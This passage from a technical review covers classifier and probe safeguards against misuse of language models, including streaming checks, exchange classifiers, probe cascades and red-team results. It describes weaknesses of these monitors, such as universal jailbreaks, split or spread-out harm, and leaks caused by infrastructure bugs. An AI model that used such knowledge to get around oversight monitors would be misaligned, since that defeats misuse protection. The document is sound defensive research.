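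OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to judge a response by whether it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, the model may broadly describe the best-known methods of car theft but not give instructions. A label on the prompt cannot express this standard, because the same question can be answered with an overview or with instructions. If a user states a clear wish to do harm, however, the model should refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

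Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. It was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

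Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the safe-completion model with the refusal-trained model on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, though the two models differ in many other ways. The faster GPT-5 model for everyday questions did better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on illicit requests but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content.

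*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research on training models to write safe, informative responses instead of bare refusals. Its own method keeps the model's refusals but makes them more explanatory and constructive.

A strict prompt check in front of a model trained this way would block the general answers that the training is meant to allow. A service can avoid this by setting a high threshold for prompts, so that it blocks only clear cases, and judging dual-use requests by the response.

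### Checking a response while it grows

The simplest way to check a response is to classify it after the served model has finished writing it. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token response would keep the user waiting for ten seconds with nothing on the screen. Streaming classification avoids this delay by scoring the response repeatedly as the model generates it.

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) calls the two approaches full and partial detection. It notes that some existing tools do partial detection with a classifier trained only on complete responses, treating each fragment as if it were complete. To train a monitor for fragments, the paper introduces FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs with a label for every token. The resulting Streaming Content Monitor runs alongside the served model and judges each new token. It trains on both the token labels and the label of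 the whole response, so that it can learn how an incomplete text is likely to continue.

When a service streams a response, the user can receive harmful text before a check catches it. Suppose the service shows tokens immediately and checks them in batches of 50. If the response turns harmful at the start of a batch, the user gets 50 harmful tokens before the check can stop it. The service can hold each batch back until it passes, which at 50 tokens per second delays the text by about a second. But if the harmful content is spread across several batches, the early ones may pass and reach the user before the score rises. Clearing the screen helps little once someone has read or copied the text, or a program using the service has stored it.

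An error in the surrounding software can have the same effect as a missed detection. In a test by Sharma and colleagues, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. In fact, a bug had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. Cunningham and colleagues later listed reliable infrastructure as a security requirement for this reason.

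A streaming check also has to decide before the response is finished. If a history lesson quotes a threat and then condemns it, a streaming classifier may stop the response at the quotation. A classifier that scores the complete text can take the condemnation into account.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The system that Sharma and colleagues published in early 2025 paired a prompt classifier with a streaming response classifier, both language models fine-tuned on synthetic data. The response classifier did not receive the prompt, so the team also trained the prompt classifier to block requests for output that would make no sense without the prompt.

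The response classifier has an extra output that gives a score p_t after each token, and it learns to predict the label of the full response. The training loss adds up the cross-entropy loss at every token:

L = λ L_text + Σ_t loss(P_t, y), where P_t = (1 − ω) p_t + ω max_(j ≤ t) p_j

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It has a small stabilising role, and λ sets its weight. The setting ω starts at 0, so each token's own score counts, and rises to 1 by three quarters of the way through training. From then on, P_t is the highest score so far.

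The running maximum matches how a service uses the scores, because one high score ends the response regardless of any later low scores. If the highest score in a harmless 100-token response comes at token 10, then with ω = 1 it enters 91 of the 100 loss terms, so training penalises it heavily. However, each term adjusts only the highest-scoring token so far, which can make training unstable. Starting with ω = 0 corrects each token's score separately until the scores are reasonable.

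The team measured what each classifier contributes by replaying a random tenth of the prompts that red-teamers (human attackers working for the developer) had sent to a prototype.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

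The prompt classifier stopped most of the attacks, and the response classifier stopped three quarters of the rest. These figures come from a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so they partly reflect how strict it was. Few attacks succeeded even without classifiers, probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the system.

An improved version, trained to detect chemical weapons content, was far less strict. Anthropic's summary of the study reports that in a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the service by 23.7%.

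The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 additional refusals. This increase was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The 4.4% figure may be slightly too favorable, because the team chose its thresholds partly by how many attacks they caught in its jailbreak dataset.

Human attackers can adapt, unlike a fixed set of prompts. Anthropic put a version of the system online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions. Four of the 339 participants got all eight answers, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a domain.

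### One classifier for the whole exchange

Further testing showed that content split or disguised between the prompt and the response got past the separate checks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both checks with an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt alone before the response starts, then scores the prompt together with the partial response each time a new batch of tokens arrives. Caching keeps the repeated scoring from using too much compute.

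The team found that its ordinary prompt classifier also worked on exchanges, so it used that classifier without special training. Both systems had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Red-teamers then tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

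| Result | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Strategies that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Relative compute | 100% | 150% |

Anthropic says that the exchange classifier cut successful attempts by more than half. The rates support that, but the exchange classifier's rate is based on only two vulnerabilities, and a third vulnerability would have raised it to 0.0133. If both systems had been equally robust, and the 15 vulnerabilities had been distributed at random in proportion to the number of queries each system received, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. Later Anthropic systems that also classify exchanges had equal or lower rates, which makes luck a less likely explanation,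 although the models and some of the questions had changed by then.

Even if the improvement is real, it may not come only from letting the classifier see the prompt. The exchange classifier was a larger model than the old response classifier, which is why the new design needs 50% more compute, and some of the gain could come from its size. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier results showed that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Running the larger classifier on responses alone, while protecting the same model, would separate the effect of seeing the prompt from the other two.

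A probe needs no extra computation to take context into account, because the activations for a response already depend on the prompt. A response probe and an exchange probe therefore differ only in their training labels. If a harmful request followed by a refusal is labelled 0, the probe learns to judge the response in context, whereas if it is labelled 1, the probe learns to flag the request as well.

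### Training a probe to score unfinished exchanges

When each exchange has only one label, ordinary training pulls the score of a harmless opening towards 0.5 if half the exchanges that begin that way later turn harmful. Cunningham and colleagues change the training in two ways.

They first average the raw scores z_t over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

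A raw score is also called a logit, and a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Like the rolling means used for pooling, this average reduces the effect of stray tokens but adds a delay. When a response turns harmful and its logits jump from −4 to 3, the average becomes positive only at the tenth harmful token.

The other change is to weight the loss at each token by a softmax of the averaged logits:

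L = Σ_t a_t × loss(σ(z̄_t), y), where a_t = e^(z̄_t / T) / Σ_j e^(z̄_j / T)

The sums start at token 16, where the first full window ends. The temperature T controls how unequal the weights are. Cunningham and colleagues use T = 1, so a token with an averaged logit of 3 has e^(3 − (−4)) = e^7 ≈ 1,100 times the weight of a token with an averaged logit of −4.

To see how this affects a harmless opening, suppose two 300-token exchanges share their first 200 tokens. One then turns harmful and is labeled 1, while the other stays harmless and is labeled 0. Suppose also that the averaged logit is 3 for the 100 harmful tokens and −4 for all the others, ignoring the start of the text and the transition. If the weights are treated as fixed, the size of the gradient on a token's score is its weight times the error |p − y|.

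| Quantity | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Opening's share of the weight in the harmful exchange | 67% | 0.2% |
| Upward pull on each opening token, from the harmful exchange | 0.0033 | 0.000009 |
| Downward pull on each opening token, from the harmless exchange | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |

With equal weights, the upward pull on the opening's score is about 55 times the downward pull, so the score rises even though nothing harmful has appeared. With softmax weights, the downward pull is about seven times the upward pull, so the score stays low.

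Softmax weights also increase the loss from false alarms. Suppose ten tokens of a harmless 300-token exchange each have an averaged logit of 3 and the rest have −4. The loss is about 0.12 with equal weights, but softmax weighting gives those ten tokens 97% of the weight and raises the loss to 2.97. The larger penalty suits streaming, where one high score is enough to stop a harmless response.

The probe still learns from a harmful exchange that it misses completely. If every averaged logit is −4, the weights are equal and the loss is about 4, so training raises the scores throughout the exchange. Once some tokens score higher than others, the higher-scoring tokens get more weight. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would not work, because −4 would get more weight than 3, and the loss would penalise the probe for correctly scoring the opening as harmless.

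McKenzie and colleagues use a similar formula, softmax pooling, to combine token scores into one score for a complete text, whereas here the softmax is used only to weight the training losses. In live use, the probe keeps an exponential moving average of the scores because this requires storing one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. The team did not try training with the moving average.

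Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on the stored attacks they had used to compare layers, at their usual threshold. The probe let through the most attacks with neither change, fewer with either one, and the fewest with both. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. The combined method also did better than the running maximum from the first Constitutional Classifiers, with or without the gradual transition.

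Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as blocked if the probe flags it at any point in the response. An attack flagged at the last token therefore counts as blocked, even if the user has already received nearly all of the response. They acknowledge that they may underestimate how many attacks succeed. A stricter test would grade only the text the user received before the flag.

### Prompt and response checks from the same features

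Legilimens (Wu et al., 2024) scores exchanges at only two points: just before the served model produces the first token of its response, and just before it produces the end marker. At the first point, the model's activations can draw on the entire prompt; at the second, they can also draw on the whole response. Legilimens takes the last layer's activations at each point and passes them to a small neural network. It uses the same kind of features and the same classifier design for three tasks, which differ in the scoring point and the labels.

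| Task | Step at which the classifier takes activations | Label is 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | First response token | the prompt is unsafe |
| Response check | End marker | the response is unsafe |
| Combined check | End marker | either one is unsafe |

The small network runs once per check, so the computation it needs does not grow with the length of the text. Wu and colleagues measured an added 0.003 milliseconds per query, beyond the served model's own work. The response check can run only when the response is complete. If a service displays text as it arrives, the user will have received all of a harmful response before the check can flag it. Running the classifier earlier would apply it to activations from the middle of a response, which were not in its training data.

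With Llama 2 as the served model, Legilimens classified four sets of prompts with 82% to 95% accuracy, 8 to 15 points above the best of seven other moderation systems. On responses from BeaverTails it reached 88.1%, slightly below the 89.5% of BeaverDam, a seven-billion-parameter model trained for that dataset. When Wu and colleagues inserted the prompts into jailbreak templates, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for Legilimens and 15.8 for BeaverDam. They had prepared Legilimens for jailbreaks by using another language model to rewrite 20% of the unsafe training prompts in that form.

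Most of the comparisons favour Legilimens, because the team trained it on the training portion of each dataset, while most of the other systems had not been trained on those datasets. The combined check was 99.6% accurate, but the team built its test set by merging BeaverTails, whose prompts are all unsafe, with an equal number of harmless examples from a dataset of general instructions. A classifier could therefore get every item right by recognising which dataset it came from. The response results are more informative, because BeaverTails contains both safe and unsafe answers to unsafe prompts.

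### Harm spread over several conversations

An exchange classifier can use earlier turns of the same conversation, but a user can spread a harmful project over several conversations or accounts. Each exchange may then be harmless on its own, so even a perfect classifier for single exchanges would pass them all.

A system that discards each exchange after scoring it cannot combine evidence from several exchanges. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a user asks 20 questions in separate exchanges, each twice as common among attackers as among other users. One such question raises the odds that the user is an attacker from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, which is far too low to justify a refusal. If the questions were independent evidence, all 20 would multiply the odds by 2^20, or about a million, making them roughly 100 to 1 that the user is an attacker. The combined evidence is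 weaker in practice because real questions are not independent. A chemistry student, for example, also asks many questions about chemistry.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues for keeping data because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction separately and then deleting it "is not sufficient". Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with its Fable 5 model for this reason. Many businesses objected, so it designed a service that lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of misuse, such as the use of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

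Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, reports that a public beta opened on 23 November 2026. When the monitoring finds a suspicious pattern, it opens a "Safety Case" that lists the category of harm and the conversations involved. The customer's security team has seven calendar days to review those conversations and respond. The beta excludes some kinds of use, including batch processing results and session data from Anthropic's managed agents.

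This kind of monitoring is slower than a streaming probe. It can lead a company to investigate or close an account, but the user has already received the individual responses by the time a pattern appears.

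## Combining a probe with a larger classifier

A probe can score every exchange using almost no compute, but a larger classifier may do better on the cases where the probe is unsure. A cascade combines the two, using a lightweight classifier to screen all the traffic and pass suspicious items to one that needs more compute. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a fast first step rejected most candidates and slower steps handled the rest.

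### What a cascade costs

The average cost of checking one exchange is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of screening an exchange, c₂ is the cost of running the larger classifier on it, and e is the share of exchanges that the screen escalates.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade without a probe. They fine-tuned the larger classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5. The screen was an internal language model about a third of that size, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. Screening makes up 77% of that, which matches the share the paper reports.

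The paper's production system uses a probe as the screen instead. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the total compute is about 0.055. That is 7.9 times less than 0.43, in line with the paper's figure of roughly eight.

Escalating fewer exchanges reduces the cost by a larger proportion when the screen is a probe instead of the language model. Halving the escalated share from 10% to 5% halves the cost with a probe, but lowers it only from 0.43 to 0.38 with the language model, because most of that cost comes from screening every exchange.

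The paper's headline saving, a factor of 40 compared with the exchange classifier that judged all traffic by itself, comes only partly from the cascade. Running the larger classifier on 5.5% of traffic instead of all of it saves a factor of 18. The remaining factor of about 2.3 comes from the larger classifier, which is cheaper to run than its predecessor thanks to a newer model and software improvements. (Cunningham and colleagues put this second saving at a factor of three, which would make the total about 55. Rounding may explain part of the gap.)

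The formula assumes that all exchanges are equally long. A long exchange gives the probe more chances to produce a high score, so the escalated exchanges may be longer than average. If they were twice as long as average, 5.5% of exchanges would contain 11% of the tokens, and the larger classifier would need twice as much computation as the formula predicts. A developer should therefore measure e as the fraction of tokens escalated, not the fraction of exchanges.

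### Harm that the screen misses

The larger classifier never receives an exchange that the screen scores as harmless throughout, so the whole system cannot catch a larger share of harmful exchanges than the screen does. If the screen catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the larger classifier catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches about 90%. A perfect larger classifier would raise this to 95%.

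Developers deal with this by setting a low threshold for the screen, where a false alarm only adds some computation. For their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues chose a screening threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-team data. They set the larger classifier's threshold separately, so that used alone it would flag 0.1% of WildChat.

If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful and the screen escalates 55,000, including 99 of the harmful ones, then 0.18% of the escalated exchanges are harmful, 18 times the rate in the whole traffic. To keep false alarms to 500 overall, the larger classifier can flag at most 0.9% of the harmless exchanges it receives. If it worked alone on the full million, that limit would be 0.05%. The looser limit makes the task easier by less than these figures suggest, because the screen has already removed the exchanges that are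 easiest to recognise as harmless.

Streaming makes the probe somewhat less likely to miss a harmful exchange. A probe that passes an exchange at token 100 can still escalate it to the larger classifier at token 300 if the response has become more explicit by then.

The remaining misses are hard to find because they look like ordinary traffic. Sending a random 0.1% of the unescalated exchanges to the larger classifier would add only about 0.001 to the example's relative compute of 0.055. But the screen in the example missed one harmful exchange in a million, and a 0.1% sample would almost certainly not include it. Random checks can reveal a screen that fails often, but finding rare failures requires people to search for them deliberately.

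### One threshold or two

Anthropic's cascades have one threshold for escalation. Below it, the exchange passes, and above it, the system consults the larger classifier. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. For a prompt with probe score s, the decision is

- pass if s ≤ τ₁
- ask the language model if τ₁ < s < τ₂
- flag if s ≥ τ₂

The upper threshold lets the system flag blatant attacks without running the language model. This saves little computation in live traffic, because few prompts are attacks. More importantly, it prevents the language model from reversing the probe's most confident detections, which helps if the probe is right more often than the language model in such cases. On prompts rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, the selected Gemini probe missed 2.4% of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%, so a system that used Flash's answer for every escalated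 prompt could miss some attacks that the probe had caught. The drawback is that nothing corrects the probe's most confident false alarms.

A small invented example shows how such a cascade can make fewer mistakes than either the probe or the larger classifier alone. The table lists six prompts from lowest to highest probe score.

| Prompt | Correct label | Language model's label |
|---|---|---|
| A | harmless | harmless |
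| B | harmless | harmful |
| C | harmful | harmful |
| D | harmless | harmless |
| E | harmful | harmless |
| F | harmful | harmful |

The language model alone misclassifies B and E. The probe alone misclassifies at least one prompt at any threshold, because harmless prompt D scores higher than harmful prompt C. If τ₁ lies between the scores of B and C, and τ₂ lies between the scores of D and E, the probe classifies A, B, E and F correctly and the language model classifies C and D correctly. The cascade then classifies all six prompts correctly and runs the language model on only two of them.

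To find good thresholds on real data, Kramár and colleagues start from a system that sends every prompt to the language model and gradually hand decisions over to the probe.

1. They sort the prompts by probe score.
2. For each number k, they calculate how the weighted error changes if the probe passes the k lowest-scoring prompts without asking the language model.
3. They do the same for flagging the k highest-scoring prompts.
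4. They combine the two results by repeatedly taking the step, at either end, that adds the least error for each call saved.

The steps at one end do not affect those at the other, so this procedure finds the best available trade-off between compute and error. Letting the probe decide a prompt can also lower the error, as it does for B and E in the example. When this happens, the error falls as the probe takes over clear cases and rises again when the probe has to decide difficult ones.

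Some points on the resulting curve require a service to switch at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues show that the point with the lowest error never requires random switching. They also caution against random decisions in misuse detection, since an attacker could repeat a prompt until the system let it through.

Both designs assume that the probe's score indicates when the larger classifier is needed. Kramár and colleagues combine probes with language models partly because language models perform better on unfamiliar data, but the cascade benefits from this only if the probe gives unfamiliar attacks a middling or high score. If the screen were their linear probe with mean pooling, which missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts, most of those attacks would never reach the language model unless the lower threshold were extremely low.

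### Averaging the two scores

In a plain cascade, the larger classifier's verdict replaces the probe's. A system can also average their raw scores:

z = α × z_probe + (1 − α) × z_large

A probe combined with a larger classifier forms an ensemble. The ensemble can outperform either classifier alone if the two tend to make different mistakes, because one classifier's score then partly offsets the other's error.

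To see how much this depends on correlation, suppose each classifier's scores for harmless exchanges follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for harmful exchanges follow the same distribution shifted up by 4.5. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges, each classifier alone misses 7.9% of the harmful ones. Averaging the two scores with equal weights keeps the means 4.5 apart but reduces both standard deviations to √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two classifiers' scores within each group.

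| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the average | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 7.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 6.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 2.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.6% |

Real scores do not follow neat bell curves, and the improvement is largest at strict thresholds like this one, where small changes in the curves' width matter a lot.

Cunningham and colleagues tested ensembles on their stored attacks, at their usual threshold. Averaging the Haiku-based classifier with the smaller language model from their first cascade helped only modestly. Averaging it with the probe let through far fewer attacks than either classifier alone, although the probe uses much less compute than the smaller language model. The probe's ranking of the attacks was also less similar to the Haiku-based classifier's ranking than the smaller language model's was.

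The probe is useful in an ensemble because it is accurate as well as weakly correlated with the external classifiers. Low correlation alone is not enough, since a classifier that scored at random would correlate with nothing and would make any ensemble worse. The probe probably makes different mistakes because its input is different. It uses the activations of the served model, which is larger and has its own training history, whereas both external classifiers are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned on the same kind of data for the same task.

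The evidence that combining classifiers helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps. For each pair of classifiers, the team chose the α that let through the fewest attacks in the test set, so the reported results are somewhat optimistic. This bias is probably small because the team tuned only one number, and when they combined the probe with the Haiku-based classifier, equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones. Choosing α on a separate set of attacks would have avoided the bias.

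Even with averaging, a cascade can catch only the harmful exchanges that the probe escalates. If the probe gives a harmful exchange a low score throughout, the larger classifier never runs, and there is no second score to average. This problem is worse when the two classifiers' mistakes are weakly correlated, because the larger classifier would have caught more of the exchanges that the probe misses. The low escalation threshold lets a cascade keep most of the benefit of the ensemble.

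Cunningham and colleagues varied that threshold to see how much escalation was necessary. On the stored attacks, a cascade with averaging that escalated roughly 1% of traffic did better than the Haiku-based classifier alone, using about a hundredth of the compute. The production system escalates more than five times as much traffic.

### Anthropic's production system

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that combines these ideas. A linear probe on the model's activations scores each exchange during generation. When the score crosses the escalation threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the final score is

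z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the system flags an exchange when z is above 0. If the probe's score is 1 and the larger classifier's is −4, z is −1.25 and the exchange passes. If the probe's score is 4 and the larger classifier's is −2, z is 1.3, so the system flags an exchange that the larger classifier alone would have passed. The weights indicate each classifier's influence only if the two sets of scores have a similar spread. If the probe's scores ranged twice as widely as the larger classifier's, the probe's influence would be well over 55%.

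The team ran the system in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring live traffic alongside the existing safeguards. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%, or about one exchange for every 110 escalated.

Red-teamers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours making about 198,000 attempts to break it. They found one serious failure (a strategy that worked on more than five of the eight weapons questions), which took 30 hours to find. No strategy worked on all eight. The table compares this system with Anthropic's three earlier designs.

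| System | Relative compute | Serious failures | Red-team attempts | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe with a language model | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

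The savings in compute are large and clear, but the failure counts are too small to rank the systems reliably by robustness. At the failure rate of the language-model cascade, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 failures on average, and one or none about half the time. One more failure would have given the probe-based system the worst rate of the last three systems. Together, these three had eight failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all the systems were equally robust, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, which is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are more robust as a group.

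Changes in the red-teaming also complicate the comparison. For both cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their grading criteria, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes should have made attacks easier to develop, which counts in favour of the cascades. However, experts working outside the reward programme found strategies that got every question answered despite the cascade of two language models, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. A count from one programme can therefore miss serious weaknesses.

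The probe-based system would refuse about 500 queries per million, more than the exchange classifier (380) or the language-model cascade (360). Some of the difference may come from changes in traffic, because Anthropic measured the earlier rates in the first week after each system went live. The probe may also be partly responsible. Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, and because it has a weight of 0.55, some of those mistakes can affect the final decision.

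### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues paired their selected probe with Gemini models, which needed only written instructions, not fine-tuning. The team tried eight other sets of instructions, but none reduced both false positives and false negatives. Unlike Anthropic's system, theirs checks only prompts, has two thresholds, and does not average the scores.

The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, so nearly all of the remaining cost comes from Flash, which must have handled roughly 2% of the prompts. Escalating more lowered the error further, up to a point. After that, additional calls to Flash increased the error, because Flash was overruling the probe in cases where the probe was more reliable. (The paper gives the best share of escalated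 prompts as 8% in its main text and about 3% in an appendix.)

The probe worked better with Flash than with the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the cost estimate left out the tokens Pro uses for reasoning. Flash missed fewer attacks in all five attack sets but raised more false alarms on harmless prompts. A cascade can benefit from Flash's lower miss rate with fewer of these false alarms, because the probe clears most ordinary prompts without sending them to Flash.

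The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The probe's error bars show how much the result would vary if the team trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while Flash's show how much it would vary with another test set of the same size. The probe's may be too narrow because they leave out variation between test sets. The team also used the test results to choose the cascade's best setting. It argues that this is harmless because it varied only one parameter, but choosing the lowest point on a noisy curve still favours the cascade a little.

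These results suggest that a cascade can roughly match Flash at a small fraction of its cost, but it is less certain that the cascade is more accurate. The cascade's cost on live traffic could also differ, because attacks make up a far larger share of the test prompts than of ordinary use.

### Systems in use

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all use classifiers on activations in their products, though they publish few details about the live versions. Google's live Gemini probes screen for cyberattacks, but Kramár and colleagues do not specify the probes' design or whether a language model reviews flagged prompts.

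The first stage of OpenAI's cascade for GPT-5 screens for a topic instead of for harm. According to the August 2025 system card, a fast classifier determines whether content is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model assigns it to a category of biological risk and determines whether the user may see it. The system covers all traffic to the GPT-5 reasoning model and its smaller version, and checks user messages, calls to external tools and final responses.

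A topic is easier to define than harm, and the screen does not have to infer the user's intent. However, it escalates every student's question about cell division. It also covers only one subject, so detecting cyberattacks requires another screen. Cunningham and colleagues identify screening by topic as the main difference from their own cascades, in which the screen already checks for attempts to obtain harmful information.

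| Part of OpenAI's cascade | Task in the test | Share of positives caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology or not | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous or harmless biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

If both detection rates applied to the same dangerous exchanges, and the mistakes were independent, the cascade would catch about 80%. The true figure for ordinary attempts is probably higher, because OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI also chose to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, even if that meant sometimes blocking safe ones.

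In another test, 19 people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours trying to jailbreak the model through its API. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks, of which three contained information that OpenAI considered useful for developing biological weapons. The final monitor would have blocked all three, but the participants had worked against a prototype, so they could not adapt to the final version.

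The reasoning monitor takes longer to run than a topic classifier. If OpenAI's system has already flagged a user, the API may withhold the response until the monitor clears it. In other cases, the monitor may run while the model writes and interrupt it if necessary.

OpenAI has since added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse. *Path to Astra*, its September 2026 post about preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, lists them among the safeguards OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6.

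Anthropic appears to have extended its probe-first design from weapons to cybersecurity. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitor three categories of cyber use in that model, which is available only to vetted partners. For the later Claude Opus 5, NeuralTrust, a security company, reports a two-stage system in which a probe screens activations across all traffic and escalates flagged conversations to a trained language model. The system lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, a normal part of secure development, but blocks the same work on compiled programs, where an attacker is more likely to need it. Anthropic can lift some blocks for security professionals it has vetted.

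In cybersecurity, a probe might need a larger classifier to apply a policy like the one for Opus 5, which treats requests to find vulnerabilities in source code differently from requests to find them in compiled programs. A probe that recognises the subject of finding vulnerabilities would escalate both kinds of request. The larger classifier, a language model, can then work out whether the user has supplied source code or a compiled program.

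Anthropic describes the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 only as AI systems that accompany the model and detect and block dangerous cyber uses, so they may or may not include probes. Unusually, the service passes a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, instead of refusing it, and tells the user about the switch (The Hacker News, 2026). Because a false alarm still gets the user an answer, though from a less capable model, Anthropic can set a lower threshold for flagging than it could if every flag led to a refusal.

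## How probes compare with separate guard models in accuracy and cost

Papers on probes often merge two claims. The first is that a language model's activations contain enough information to classify text about as well as a guard model can. The second is that a probe needs almost no extra computation to get this information. The first claim can hold for any language model, but the second holds only if the probed model is already processing the text for a user.

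In a study of high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues fitted probes to Llama 3.3 70B and reported that they need about a million times less computation than guard models of similar accuracy. They assumed that Llama is already answering the user. If a developer ran Llama only to supply activations, each token would take about 140 billion operations, nearly nine times as many as a guard model with eight billion parameters needs.

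### The cost per token

A linear probe on L layers of width d needs about 2 × L × d operations per token, and a guard model with N parameters needs about 2 × N. Cunningham and colleagues apply these formulas to Google's open models, comparing a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B with Gemma 3 4B as a guard model. They assume that the 27B model has 46 layers and a width of 4,096.

| What runs | Operations per token | Compared with the guard model |
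|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 8,192 | about a millionth |
| Linear probe on all 46 layers | 377,000 | about 1/21,000 |
| Guard model with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 1 |
| The 27-billion-parameter model, run only for the probe | 54 billion | about 7 times as much |

Even with twice as many layers and twice the width, the all-layer probe would need 1.5 million operations per token, about 5,000 times fewer than the guard model.

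However, counting operations understates the delay. Meyoyan and Del Corro timed a three-billion-parameter Llama model as it processed a prompt and generated one token, first alone and then with different classifiers.

| Setup | Time per prompt | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Served model alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With a fixed-pooling probe | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With a self-attention probe | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
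| After ToxicChat-T5 (0.8 billion parameters) | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
| After WildGuard (7 billion) | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |
| After Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

The fixed-pooling probe adds 12% to the time despite its small size, probably because the software has to collect and combine activations from every layer. The guard models add far more, but each of them finishes before the served model starts, and two are larger than the served model. The delay would be less noticeable if a service ran a guard model alongside a much larger served model.

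The compute estimate for SIREN, the multi-layer probe that Jiao and colleagues built, is harder to interpret. They calculate that guard models need about four times as much computation as SIREN for a 128-token text and a four-token verdict. Their formula for guard models includes the work of generating the verdict but leaves out the work of reading the text. For a model with four billion parameters, reading 128 tokens takes about 1,020 billion operations and also produces the first token of the verdict. The other three tokens add only 24 billion operations.

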